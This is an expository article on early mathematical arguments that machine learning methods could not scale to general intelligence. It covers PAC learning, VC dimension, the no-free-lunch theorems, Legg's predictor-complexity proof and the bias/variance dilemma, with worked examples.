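# Early mathematical arguments that machine learning could not scale to general intelligence

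## What the arguments claimed and the terms they use

Between about 1990 and 2010, some statisticians and computer scientists argued on mathematical grounds that particular machine-learning methods would never reach human-like perception, language or reasoning, however much data or computing power they had. Machine-learning programs learn a skill from examples instead of from explicit instructions. Some of the arguments were about neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple adjustable units. Others, mostly later, were about the competitors of many-layered networks, especially the support vector machine (SVM), which judges a new input by its similarity to stored training examples.

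In the 2000s, continuing with support vector machines (SVMs) looked promising. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) had listed applications from handwritten digits to face detection and text categorization, and reported that in most of them SVMs matched or clearly beat competing methods. *The Mathematics of Learning* (Poggio and Smale, 2003) called learning "a gateway to understanding intelligence in brains and machines" and centred its account on an algorithm closely related to the SVM. Theorems also showed that such machines can approximate any continuous function. This raised the question of whether they, or nearest-neighbour methods, or small neural networks, would reach general intelligence with more data and faster computers.

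Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who both worked on neural networks, rejected the hopeful attitude that they called "denial" in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007) and paraphrased as "Why would we need anything else?" Understanding their answer, and the older arguments behind it, requires a few terms.

### The terms, on one example

Recognizing handwritten digits is an example of a machine learning task. MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. A program receives the 784 grey values of an image and has to output the digit. The 60,000 training images with their correct labels are the *training set*.

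The *function class* (or hypothesis space) is the set of all input-output rules that training could produce. In one simple class, each rule multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one. A kernel machine, such as the well-known SVM, also stores training images, but it adds up their similarity scores with the new image, each multiplied by a learned weight. The kernel is the function that computes these scores, and it is *local* if the score falls towards zero as the distance between two images grows. The Gaussian kernel is the usual example.

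*Generalization error* is a trained model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. Researchers estimate it from errors on a test set. For example, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel misclassifies 1.4% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, or about 140 images. Poggio and Smale split generalization error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best rule in the function class. Sample error is the additional error that comes from choosing a rule using a finite training set. For a fixed class, more data reduces only the sample error. If no weighted sum of pixels classifies digits well, a model limited to such sums will perform poorly however many training digits it has.

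*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error. *Consistency* is a weaker property, meaning that a method's error approaches the best possible error as the number of examples goes to infinity. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, proved that several types of SVM are consistent whatever the source of the data. The proof shows that these SVMs can learn any classification task with unlimited data, but not how fast they learn it. Steinwart and Scovel (2004), in *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, start from Devroye's theorem that no learning algorithm approaches the best error at one uniform rate for all data sources. For any method and any proposed rate, there is a data source on which the method learns more slowly. The dispute was therefore about learning from the number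 of examples people could actually collect, rather than from unlimited data.

The remaining term is *inductive bias*, or prior, which means whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others before it sees data. Burges points out that if the pixels of every digit image are shuffled in the same random way, a large class of SVMs will give exactly the same results, while the best neural networks of the time would do much worse, because they, unlike the SVMs, were designed to treat neighbouring pixels as related. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel still has a bias, because it prefers smooth functions, which give nearly equal scores to images with nearly equal pixel values. Bengio and LeCun say a designer can build in such preferences in three places: the representation of the data, the architecture of the machine, and the loss function with its regularizer, which together rank the candidate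 functions.

### PAC learning and VC dimension

Much of the theory behind these arguments goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant asked which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. His definition requires a single algorithm that works for every concept in the class and every probability distribution over the examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must output a rule with error at most 1/h. For h = 100, that means at least a 99% chance of a rule that errs at most 1% of the time. The running time may grow only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power, so not like 2ⁿ) in h, the number of variables and the size of the concept. The framework was later named *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

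Valiant proved that three kinds of logical expression are learnable in this sense, in some cases with the help of an oracle that answers the learner's queries. He also argued that if strong enough ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute cannot feasibly be learned. Suppose an attacker sees the encryptions of many messages of his own choosing and still cannot work out, even approximately, how to encrypt new ones. Then no feasible algorithm can learn the encryption function from examples, although anyone with the key can compute it easily.

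The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a function class is. Take some points and give each one of two labels. If the class contains a matching function for every possible labelling, it *shatters* those points, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Now let the class be all straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side of the line. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight labellings, and a line can produce each of them. With four points this always fails. If they form a quadrilateral, give opposite corners the same label, and no line will separate the two pairs; if one point lies inside the triangle of the other three, give it the label that the others lack. The VC dimension of a line in the plane is therefore three. (Three points in a row also defeat a line, but the definition asks only that some set of three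 works.)

A weighted-sum classifier in n dimensions has VC dimension n + 1, so the one for MNIST has VC dimension 785. A classifier's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of adjustable parameters. Burges reproduces an example by Levin and Denker, a classifier that takes the sign of sin(αx), which has α as its only parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, tied this quantity to sample complexity. Leaving computing time aside, they proved that a class is learnable, with one sample size that serves for every concept and every distribution, if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Any rule from the class that fits the whole sample will then have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the sample reaches

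m = max[(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)].

(Blumer and colleagues call a rule that fits its sample "consistent", which is a different property from the statistical consistency above.)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,700 examples for a line in the plane. If the task is to tell 3s from all other digits in MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and some weighting of the 784 pixels does this perfectly, the formula gives about 441,000 images for the same ε and δ. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises that to about 6.5 million.

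The formula gives a number of images that is enough for any possible source. The real source may need far fewer, so the formula doesn't show that 60,000 are too few. Nearest-neighbour classification can perform well despite having an infinite VC dimension, which Burges calls a cautionary tale. He also shows that SVMs can have an infinite VC dimension, and when he wrote he knew of no theory that guaranteed their good results.

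### Four different limits

"This method will not scale" can mean at least four things, and writers on the subject switch between them. Bengio and LeCun want learning algorithms to be efficient in three respects: computational (the work done in training and use), statistical (the number of examples) and human (the labour of tailoring the method to a task). Compact representation is a fourth, separate issue that underlies these three.

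A lookup table can represent any digit reader, but for black-and-white images of 784 pixels it would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, roughly 10²³⁶. By Bengio and LeCun's account, the largest table that could fit on a single chip in 2006 had about 32 input bits, or 2³² entries. The theorems showing that kernel machines and shallow neural networks can approximate any function have the same weakness, because they put no limit on the size of the machine.

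The number of examples a learner needs is a separate limit from its size, though the two often go together. The lookup table fails here too, because an entry for one image carries no information about any other, so the learner would have to see every image. To avoid this, a learner needs a bias that carries information from the images it has seen to those it has not. The good results of classifiers with infinite VC dimension are a reason for caution about assuming that a big machine must need many examples.

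Training time can be prohibitive even when the size of the program and the number of examples are manageable. Consider all classifiers that can be written as programs of 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, and a finite class has a VC dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, here 100,000. By the formula of Blumer and colleagues, about 56 million examples are enough to get within 10% error if the class contains a correct program. But the learner still has to find a program that fits the examples, and there are far too many to try them all. Valiant's cipher argument is a reason to think that no general shortcut exists. A more ordinary problem is that some training algorithms need time and memory that grow with the square of the number of examples, which Bengio (2007) complained of in his summer-school lectures, *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*.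 A table of similarities between all pairs of MNIST training images has 3.6 billion entries, and a hundred times as many images would make it ten thousand times larger.

The remaining option is human design. An engineer who knows that a slanted 7 is still a 7 can straighten the images first, and a plain classifier will then do better. Bengio and LeCun call this strategy "defeatism", though they concede that it was the most popular way to apply machine learning and often brought quick results. They object to the total amount of work, because a system that recognizes thousands of kinds of object and reads every type of text would need new engineering for each. Valiant had made a similar point in 1984, when he wrote that if the learnable classes were as narrow as he suspected, a teacher would have to pick out, name and order the intermediate concepts "in the manner of a programmer".

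Easing one limit can make another worse. Building in knowledge by hand reduces the number of examples needed but takes more labour, and a richer function class may remove an approximation error but make training harder. A proof about one limit therefore does not apply to the others without further argument.

### The common form of the arguments

Stripped down, most of the arguments run like this:

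1. A theorem sets a minimum on what a certain class of methods needs (examples, components or computing steps) for functions with a certain property.
2. The tasks that make up intelligence have that property.
3. So no feasible amount of data or computing will bring those methods to intelligence.

Bengio and LeCun use the term *AI-set* for the set of all tasks that an intelligent agent should be able to learn. They claim that this set contains many highly varying functions, which change value or direction many times across the inputs of interest. Their theorems concern the resources that kernel machines with a local kernel need to learn such functions.

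The premise that connects a theorem to a real task is usually an empirical claim, and most of the later evidence from larger models and datasets bears on it. No theorem establishes how much the function from pixels to digits varies, or the function from a sentence to its meaning. Bengio and LeCun are fairly open about this. They think the amount of variation matters more than the number of dimensions, and they grant that a smooth function approximates many high-dimensional functions well enough. They also describe MNIST as particularly favourable to methods that match stored templates, so digits are a weak example of their premise, and photographs with cluttered backgrounds are a better one.

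The theorems can also be narrower than the claims people base on them. A lower bound for computing a function exactly may not hold for approximating it, and a guarantee that fails for some distribution may hold for the distribution of real data. Each limit applies only to the methods named in the theorem. Bengio and LeCun still considered machine intelligence feasible, citing the brains of humans and higher animals as proof, and recommended deep networks as the way to achieve it.

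### The main works and their targets

- 1969: Minsky and Papert, *Perceptrons*. Target: perceptrons, which put one trainable layer on top of fixed features.
- 1984: Valiant. Target: any learner with feasible running time that has to cope with every easily computed function.
- 1987: Håstad's theorems on logic circuits of limited depth. They concern circuits, and others later turned them against shallow learning machines.
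- 1989: Blumer and colleagues. Target: any learner, with any amount of computation, that faces a class of infinite VC dimension.
- 1989: Kearns and Valiant, on cryptographic limits to learning Boolean formulae and finite automata. Target: any learner with feasible running time.
- 1992: Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat. Target: neural networks and other flexible learners with little built-in structure.
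- 1996: Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems. Target: any method that claims to be completely general.
- 2005–2006: Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux. Target: kernel machines with local kernels.
- 2007: Bengio and LeCun. Target: the same kernel machines, and shallow architectures in general, including neural networks with a single hidden layer.
- 2007: Bengio, Delalleau and Simard. Target: decision trees, which split the input space into regions and give one answer in each.
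- 2009: Bengio, *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*. Target: shallow architectures and local learners again, at greater length.

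## No-free-lunch theorems and the search for a general learner

The broadest mathematical argument applies to every learner, including kernel machines and neural networks. It comes from the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Some readers concluded from these theorems that a general learning method, and therefore general AI, is impossible. Bengio and LeCun used the theorems for a more modest purpose.

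### The theorem for learning from examples

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) considers a learner that receives some labelled inputs and guesses the whole function from inputs to labels. He measures only the *off-training-set error*, which is the error rate on inputs outside the training set. He proves that for a finite set of inputs, two possible labels and no noise, every learner has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2 when averaged over all functions from inputs to labels with equal weight. This is the same as random guessing, and it holds whenever the training set leaves out at least one input.

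A small example from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the proof. Bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose the learner has labels for five of the eight kinds, all bland. The other three can be bland or tasty in 2³ = 8 ways, which count equally in the average. The table compares a learner that predicts bland for those three with one that predicts tasty.

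| True labels of the three unseen bowls | Number of ways | Errors when predicting "bland" for all three | Errors when predicting "tasty" for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bland | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One tasty | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two tasty | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All tasty | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over the 8 ways | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A learner with mixed predictions does no better. Whatever it predicts for the three bowls, one completion gives no errors, three give one error, three give two errors, and one gives three errors. The same count holds for any other labels on the first five bowls, so the average over all 256 rules is also 1.5 errors out of three.

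Wolpert applied the result to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between methods by testing each on data held out from its training. "Anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the worst score, does just as well when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

He also used the theorem to dispute a common reading of the guarantees based on VC dimension. According to Wolpert, a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together justify the conclusion that the off-training-set error is probably small. This is compatible with the guarantee of Blumer and colleagues, which limits how often a bad rule fits the sample by luck but does not give the probability that a rule is good once it has fitted. Blumer and colleagues also include training-set inputs in their error rate, while Wolpert leaves them out. Take a class with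 only two rules, "all bowls are bland" and "all bowls are tasty". If every label is a coin flip, one of these rules fits five labelled bowls only 2 times in 32, and when it does, the other three labels are still coin flips.

### The theorem for optimization

In optimization, the task is to find an input that gives a function a low value, for example a short route through many cities. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers functions with a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible values. An algorithm evaluates one input at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the values found so far to choose the next input. The first theorem compares any two such algorithms after the same number of evaluations. For any particular sequence of values, the probability that an algorithm finds that sequence, summed over all possible functions, is the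 same for both. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average over all possible functions for both algorithms.

With three points and costs of 0 or 1, there are eight possible cost functions. After two evaluations, every algorithm has found a 0 on exactly six of them, however it chooses the second point. Even an algorithm that moves toward higher costs does as well across all eight functions as one that moves toward lower costs. The result also covers algorithms that make random choices. It doesn't count computing time or repeated evaluations of the same point, which many practical algorithms make.

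Wolpert and Macready point out that even when two algorithms have the same average performance, one may beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose narrowly on many others. Someone who fears the worst case would still prefer the first algorithm.

All algorithms can perform equally well on average even over a set that does not include every possible function. According to the abstract of Igel and Toussaint (2003), reproduced on the reference website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, this happens for a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a member's values among its inputs always produces a function that is also in the set. A set that contains one smooth function must therefore contain every scrambled version of it. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people actually want to solve are unlikely to form such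 a set.

### The popular argument against general AI

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, report that people often cite the theorems to argue that there is no such thing as a general-purpose algorithm. The argument against general AI adds one step:

1. Averaged over all possible functions, no learner beats random guessing.
2. A general intelligence would have to beat random guessing on that average.
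3. So no machine can have general intelligence.

The first premise is a theorem, but the second is false of anything that people normally call intelligent. If a person tastes the five bowls and then labels the other three, she too averages 1.5 errors over the eight completions. The proof doesn't depend on what the learner is made of, so if the argument ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in humans too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems concern fixed procedures for turning data into conclusions, and that everyday human reasoning may not be such a procedure. But the argument still fails, because if the unseen labels are coin flips, any guess has the same expected error, however the guesser arrived at it.

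The theorems do not support the possible reply that machines, unlike humans, inherit no useful biases from evolution. This worry may be serious, but it concerns what engineers can build into a machine or let it learn.

The uniform average also assumes a very strange world. Most of the 256 oatmeal rules have no real pattern, and the share of functions that do have one shrinks further as inputs are added. Rao and colleagues, in a 1995 analysis cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, describe the uniform average as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If all labellings of images with the ten digits were equally likely, a learner would get about 1,000 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set right, but an SVM with a Gaussian kernel gets about 9,860 right.

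Wolpert does not deny any of this. He writes that he is not claiming that all algorithms perform equally in practice, only that one cannot prove a difference without assumptions about the target function. Wolpert and Macready likewise grant that no practitioner faces a uniform spread of problems, but they add that this is not enough to justify a choice of algorithm, because the practitioner has to know the structure of the problems and build it into the algorithm. Wolpert also rejects the objection that the uniform average is an unusual case. He regards the uniform weighting as typical because the learners also tie when one averages over all the ways of weighting the functions.

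Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the second average raises the same question as the first, because nobody has given a reason to weight all the weightings equally. They also question whether it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over "learning situations". They seem right that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution before he can ask others to justify a different one. A bias can also help a learner without being justified. If it happens to suit the learner's problems, the learner will do well even if nobody could have proved this in advance.

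A weaker statement still holds without the uniform average. Any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) complains that people often cite Wolpert's paper without reading it, and sums up the paper's message as "You can't learn from data without making assumptions".

### Bengio and LeCun's use of the theorem

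Bengio and LeCun need only the weaker statement that every learning model performs poorly on some data distribution. From this they conclude that the quest for a completely general learning method is "doomed to failure", and they immediately replace it with the goal of a learner suited to the AI-set. They say the human brain is not a counterexample, because it only looks general-purpose and is in fact "extremely restricted in its ability to learn high-dimensional functions".

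The no-free-lunch theorem supports Bengio and LeCun against the "denial" of kernel enthusiasts, because a Gaussian kernel's bias toward smooth functions cannot suit every task. But the theorem does not establish which bias suits which task, so Bengio and LeCun needed separate arguments about vision and language to show that a Gaussian kernel is wrong for those tasks.

Bengio and LeCun also needed a reason to think that the new goal was easier than the old one. The AI-set is a tiny part of all possible functions, and describing it could take so much information that nobody could ever write it down. To show that this need not be so, they borrow an example that LeCun and Denker published in 1992, the wiring of the optic nerve, which connects the retina to the visual areas of the brain. If all ways of connecting its millions of fibres were equally probable beforehand, they say, the genome would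 not have enough bits to specify the correct wiring, and no lifetime would be long enough to learn it. But a pattern that keeps neighbouring points next to each other is very good and takes so little information that concentration gradients of nerve growth factors can specify it.

The claim about the genome is too strong. A list of the correct connections for one million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 factorial), while the human genome has about three billion letters worth two bits each, so the list would fit. The example still works without that claim, because it only has to show that a bias can be both short to describe and very informative. Bengio and LeCun's explanation for this apparent luck is that the brain exists in the same physical world it has to model, so properties of that world, such as its number of dimensions, are easy to build into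 the brain.

Bengio and LeCun distinguish *strong priors*, which favour a very small set of functions for a particular task, from *broad priors*, which favour a wider set that suits many tasks. Preferring functions with short programs would be a broad prior. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, changes its value whenever any single bit changes, so a learner that relies on smoothness has great trouble with it. But parity can be computed by an extremely short C program, so a learner that preferred short C programs could find it from few examples. They use this example to show that a function can vary a great deal and still be learnable without task-specific knowledge, though they do not recommend building such a learner. Their practical suggestions were the connection patterns of convolutional networks for vision and, more generally, functions made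 of many levels of simpler functions.

Their strategy, which they called "optimism," was to look for models that cover as much of the AI-set as possible with as little hand-made knowledge per task as possible. Evidence from one nerve is weak support for the idea that the whole AI-set has a short description, and they wrote only that "we are allowed to hope" it does. The later gains from training similar networks on more data in many different fields are better evidence.

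### Why learning theory survives

The result that no learner is better than any other on average seems hard to reconcile with decades of learning theory. It implies that choosing the rule with the most training errors works as well, on average, as choosing the rule with the fewest. Yet textbooks prove that choosing the rule with the fewest is a good method, and nobody recommends the opposite.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of learning algorithm. A *data-only* algorithm takes in only data and outputs a conclusion, and the theorems concern this kind. A *model-dependent* algorithm also takes in a model, which is a class of candidate rules or a prior distribution that the user chooses for the task. Many standard methods are model-dependent, including Bayesian learning, which has no defined output until someone supplies a prior. One can prove that such a method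 does as well as possible *relative to the model*, and most guarantees in learning theory have this form.

In the oatmeal example, a model can make learning possible. Suppose the model is that at most one feature matters, so a bowl's tastiness depends on temperature alone, colour alone, smell alone or nothing. That leaves 8 of the 256 rules, which are "always tasty", "always bland" and two for each feature. Any two of these rules disagree on at least four of the eight bowls. Two different rules therefore cannot both fit five labelled bowls, because only three bowls are left for them to disagree on. If the true rule is in the model, the learner that minimizes training errors will find it and make no mistakes on the unseen bowls. The learner that maximizes training errors will pick the exact opposite rule and get all three wrong. The average over all 256 rules is still 1.5 errors, but it no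 longer matters to someone who has good reason to believe the model.

This leaves the question of why anyone should believe the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare it to David Hume's problem of induction, in which any inference from past to future seems to assume that nature is uniform. They follow philosophers who reply that each inference needs *some* assumption about its subject, but that no single assumption is needed for all inferences. An engineer whose program recognises digits has to defend assumptions about digits, not a principle about the universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that each local assumption also needs a justification, so this reply does not fully answer the sceptic.

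Their account only partly fits Bengio and LeCun's proposal. A learner for the whole AI-set should need little input from its user for each new task, so most of its assumptions must be built in from the start. Anyone proposing such a learner must then defend a fairly large assumption about what the tasks of intelligent agents have in common.

### Legg's proof that powerful predictors are complex

The no-free-lunch theorems give functions with no pattern the same weight as any others. One could still hope for a learner that handles every function with a pattern, meaning every function that some computer program can generate. Ray Solomonoff described such a learner in 1964. In outline, it combines the predictions of all programs, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards programs that have predicted well. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the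 mathematics. If a prediction's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the combination's total loss exceeds that of any program with starting weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a program with a starting weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence.

But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a computable method could come close and still be simple. In his setting, a predictor with unlimited time and memory reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next symbol. It *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

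The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence by running it and always writing down the opposite of its guess. If the predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards repeats the last symbol, this gives 101010… The predictor is wrong at every step.
2. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions for flipping the guesses. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor.
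3. So a predictor that learns *every* sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Otherwise its own flipped sequence would be among those it has to learn.

Legg also showed that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can learn all sequences of complexity up to n. He used the same ideas to show that, in any consistent formal system that can express such claims, once n is large enough nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all these sequences, although such predictors exist. He put this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) wrote in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that there is "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable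 data.

This seems to undermine the idea that a short training program could become highly capable by processing a great deal of data. Legg does not discuss that case, but in his terms the training program is the predictor and the training data are the part of the sequence it has read so far. If the program is 100,000 bits long, there is some sequence of about the same complexity that it will never learn. But it can still learn other sequences that are far more complex than itself. Legg's simple example is a random string that repeats forever. A few lines of code that look for repetitions will learn it even if the string is a million bits long, because the million bits come from the data. Most of the information in a large trained network can come from its data in the same way.

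Legg weakened the threat further by showing that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. To predict the next symbol after n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one that matches the data. Only sequences that take an astronomical time to compute therefore require a complex predictor, and speech, text and images are presumably not among them.

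This predictor is impractical because after 100 symbols its next guess would take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A learner that runs at a reasonable speed still has its own flipped sequence, which takes only slightly longer to compute than the learner's guesses. Such a sequence could arise if an opponent used a copy of the learner to contradict each guess, but there is no evident reason to expect one in ordinary language or photographs. Legg's theorem rules out a simple learner that can learn to predict *all* patterns up to a high complexity, but leaves open whether a simple learner can learn to predict the patterns that matter to people.

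### Whether neural networks have a suitable bias

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the no-free-lunch theorems may not restrict machine learning in practice. Nearly all strings of a given length are incompressible, and fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The theorems average over all functions, so almost all the functions they count are incompressible. The researchers consider such functions extremely uncommon in practice. They argue that real-world problems share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it well.

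In work that Sterkenburg describes, Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on yes/no functions like the oatmeal rules. They set the parameters of an untrained, fully connected neural network at random and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function roughly followed 2⁻ᴷ, where K is an estimate of its complexity from a standard compression method (Lempel-Ziv), whereas under a uniform prior every function would be equally likely. By that formula, a function with a description ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this built-in preference helps explain why deep networks perform well on new data, and they see a resemblance to Solomonoff's method.

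Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to it. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so it prefers what is simple by its own measure. With the right choice of details in Solomonoff's method, any given predictor even counts as an approximation to it. A network that prefers what Lempel-Ziv compresses well has one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits. Parity shows how much the measure matters. It is among the simplest functions if measured by the length of its C program, but as complicated as a function can be if measured by how often its value changes between neighbouring inputs.

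## The 1992 argument that perception needs too many examples

The no-free-lunch theorems establish that a learner needs some bias, but not how strong the bias must be or how many examples could make up for a weak one. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat tried to answer these questions for the neural networks of their day in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They concluded that a network with almost no built-in knowledge could in principle learn to recognize objects or speech, but would need more examples than anyone could collect.

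### The argument

Their main target was the layered network trained by *backpropagation*, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributes to the error on the training set and then shifts all the weights to reduce it. The argument has five steps:

1. Such a network is a general-purpose statistical estimator. If it grows along with its training set, it can approach the best possible predictions on any task.
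2. The error of any estimator splits into two parts, bias and variance.
3. A learner flexible enough to have little bias on every task reacts strongly to the particular examples it happens to see, so its variance is high.
4. Only a larger training set can make both parts small, and for tasks like vision it would have to be impossibly large.
5. Designers must therefore build the important structure into the machine before it learns.

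The first step of the argument is to classify neural networks as *nonparametric* methods, which statisticians already knew well. A *parametric* method assumes the form of the answer, such as a straight line, and estimates a few numbers, while a nonparametric method doesn't assume a form. Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods are nonparametric, and so are neural networks if the designer keeps adding hidden units (the adjustable units between input and output) as data accumulate. All these methods are consistent, and Geman and colleagues saw little other reason to prefer one over another. They knew of no reason why hidden units should do much better than Gaussian kernels. Bengio and LeCun later claimed that there was such a reason for networks with many layers, but the networks in the 1992 experiments had only one hidden layer.

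### Bias and variance

Take one input x, and let g be the best possible prediction there, which is the average of the correct outputs for that input. Let f be the prediction of a trained machine. It depends on the training set, so another sample of the same size would have given another f. Let f̄ be the average of f over all such samples. Then

f − g = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g).

Squaring both sides gives

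(f − g)² = (f − f̄)² + (f̄ − g)² + 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − g).

Now average over training sets. The difference f̄ − g is the same for all of them, and f − f̄ averages to zero, so the last term disappears:

average of (f − g)² = (f̄ − g)² + average of (f − f̄)².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. If the outputs are noisy, their scatter around g adds a third term that no learner can remove.

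An inductive bias is a preference for some functions over others. It causes statistical bias, which in this sense is an error, only when it favors the wrong functions for the task. Geman and colleagues call both "bias", and their advice to "design" bias means choosing a preference that does no harm.

Suppose y equals x² plus noise with a variance of 3, and someone measures y once at each whole number x. A learner that doesn't know the formula has to predict y at x = 0, where the right answer is 0, by averaging the nearest measurements.

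| Measurements averaged | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 (from −1 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 5 (from −2 to 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 (from −1 to 1, at every half) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

With one measurement, the learner is right on average, but its estimates vary with the noise. Using five makes the estimates steadier but flattens the bottom of the curve, and three is the best compromise. Bias and variance both fall below their values for three only in the last row, where the measurements are twice as close together. An image has hundreds of inputs instead of one, so covering its input space densely takes far more than twice the data.

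### The experiments

To measure bias and variance, Geman and colleagues trained the same method on many different samples. In a test with artificial data, networks learned to tell whether a point in a rectangle lay above or below a wavy line, using 100 training sets of 100 labelled points each. When the labels were always correct, a network with 15 hidden units did best. When the labels near the line were partly random, a network with a single hidden unit did best, because the larger network was fitting random noise in the sample.

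Their real data were 1,200 handwritten digits that Isabelle Guyon had collected from 12 people at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Each was a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image. The writers had copied a standard model for each digit, which made the task rather easy, so Geman and colleagues made it harder by flipping each pixel with a probability of 20%. They kept 600 images for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other 600, with 20 examples of each digit in every set.

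The nearest-neighbour method measured the distance between two images by counting the pixels that differed. Averaging over more neighbours raised the bias and lowered the variance, as expected. The networks' results were harder to interpret. A network with four hidden units did best after about 100 rounds of training and then got worse, although its fit to the training digits kept improving. Bias fell and variance rose as hidden units were added, except that variance dipped again in the largest networks, which Geman and colleagues attributed to stopping the training early. The largest network had 24 hidden units and about 6,400 weights, and was trained on 200 digits. At best, the networks misread roughly 40% of the noisy digits. Later experiments reopened the question of whether variance must keep rising with the number of weights.

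A further experiment on the clean digits illustrated the remedy. The best network and the best nearest-neighbour classifier performed almost identically. Geman and colleagues then replaced the pixel count with *elastic matching*, a hand-designed distance that measures how much one image must be deformed to match the other. Shifting an image adds nothing to this distance, and slightly changing the angle of a stroke adds little. With elastic matching, the nearest-neighbour method improved significantly and beat the network.

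This is good evidence that a suitable bias helps when examples are scarce, but only weak evidence that nothing else would have helped, because the experiment did not include a much larger training set. MNIST later allowed a rough comparison, though its images are different. Trained on its far larger set, even an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which has no built-in treatment of deformation, makes very few mistakes.

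### Sample size and faster hardware

Geman and colleagues based their pessimism on harder tasks than these. They imagined a machine that reads every handwritten character a person can read, regardless of the writing tool, material, size, lighting or damage to the page. Consistency holds even for this task, but they wrote that a sufficiently large training set for such tasks "exists only in theory".

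They reasoned that the examples would never cover the space of possible images, so the machine would have to *extrapolate*, or generalize to cases unlike any it had seen. A flexible learner extrapolates by continuity or simplicity, but neither is guaranteed to be right for the task. In the wavy-line example, a nearest-neighbour classifier has no basis for continuing the waves beyond the edge of the rectangle. A designer could build in a preference for periodic curves, but would first have to know that the answer was periodic.

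They accepted that flexible methods could work on some problems. General Motors had used decision trees to find settings for a metal-casting process with 80 variables, from only 470 examples, and had cut its scrap rate by over 75%. They argued that this worked because the engineers only needed to find one region of settings that gave good castings, and did not have to predict the result of every setting. Lenders had records of many thousands of loans, each described by about 20 variables. Vision had a more ambitious goal than the casting problem and fewer examples per variable than the lending problem.

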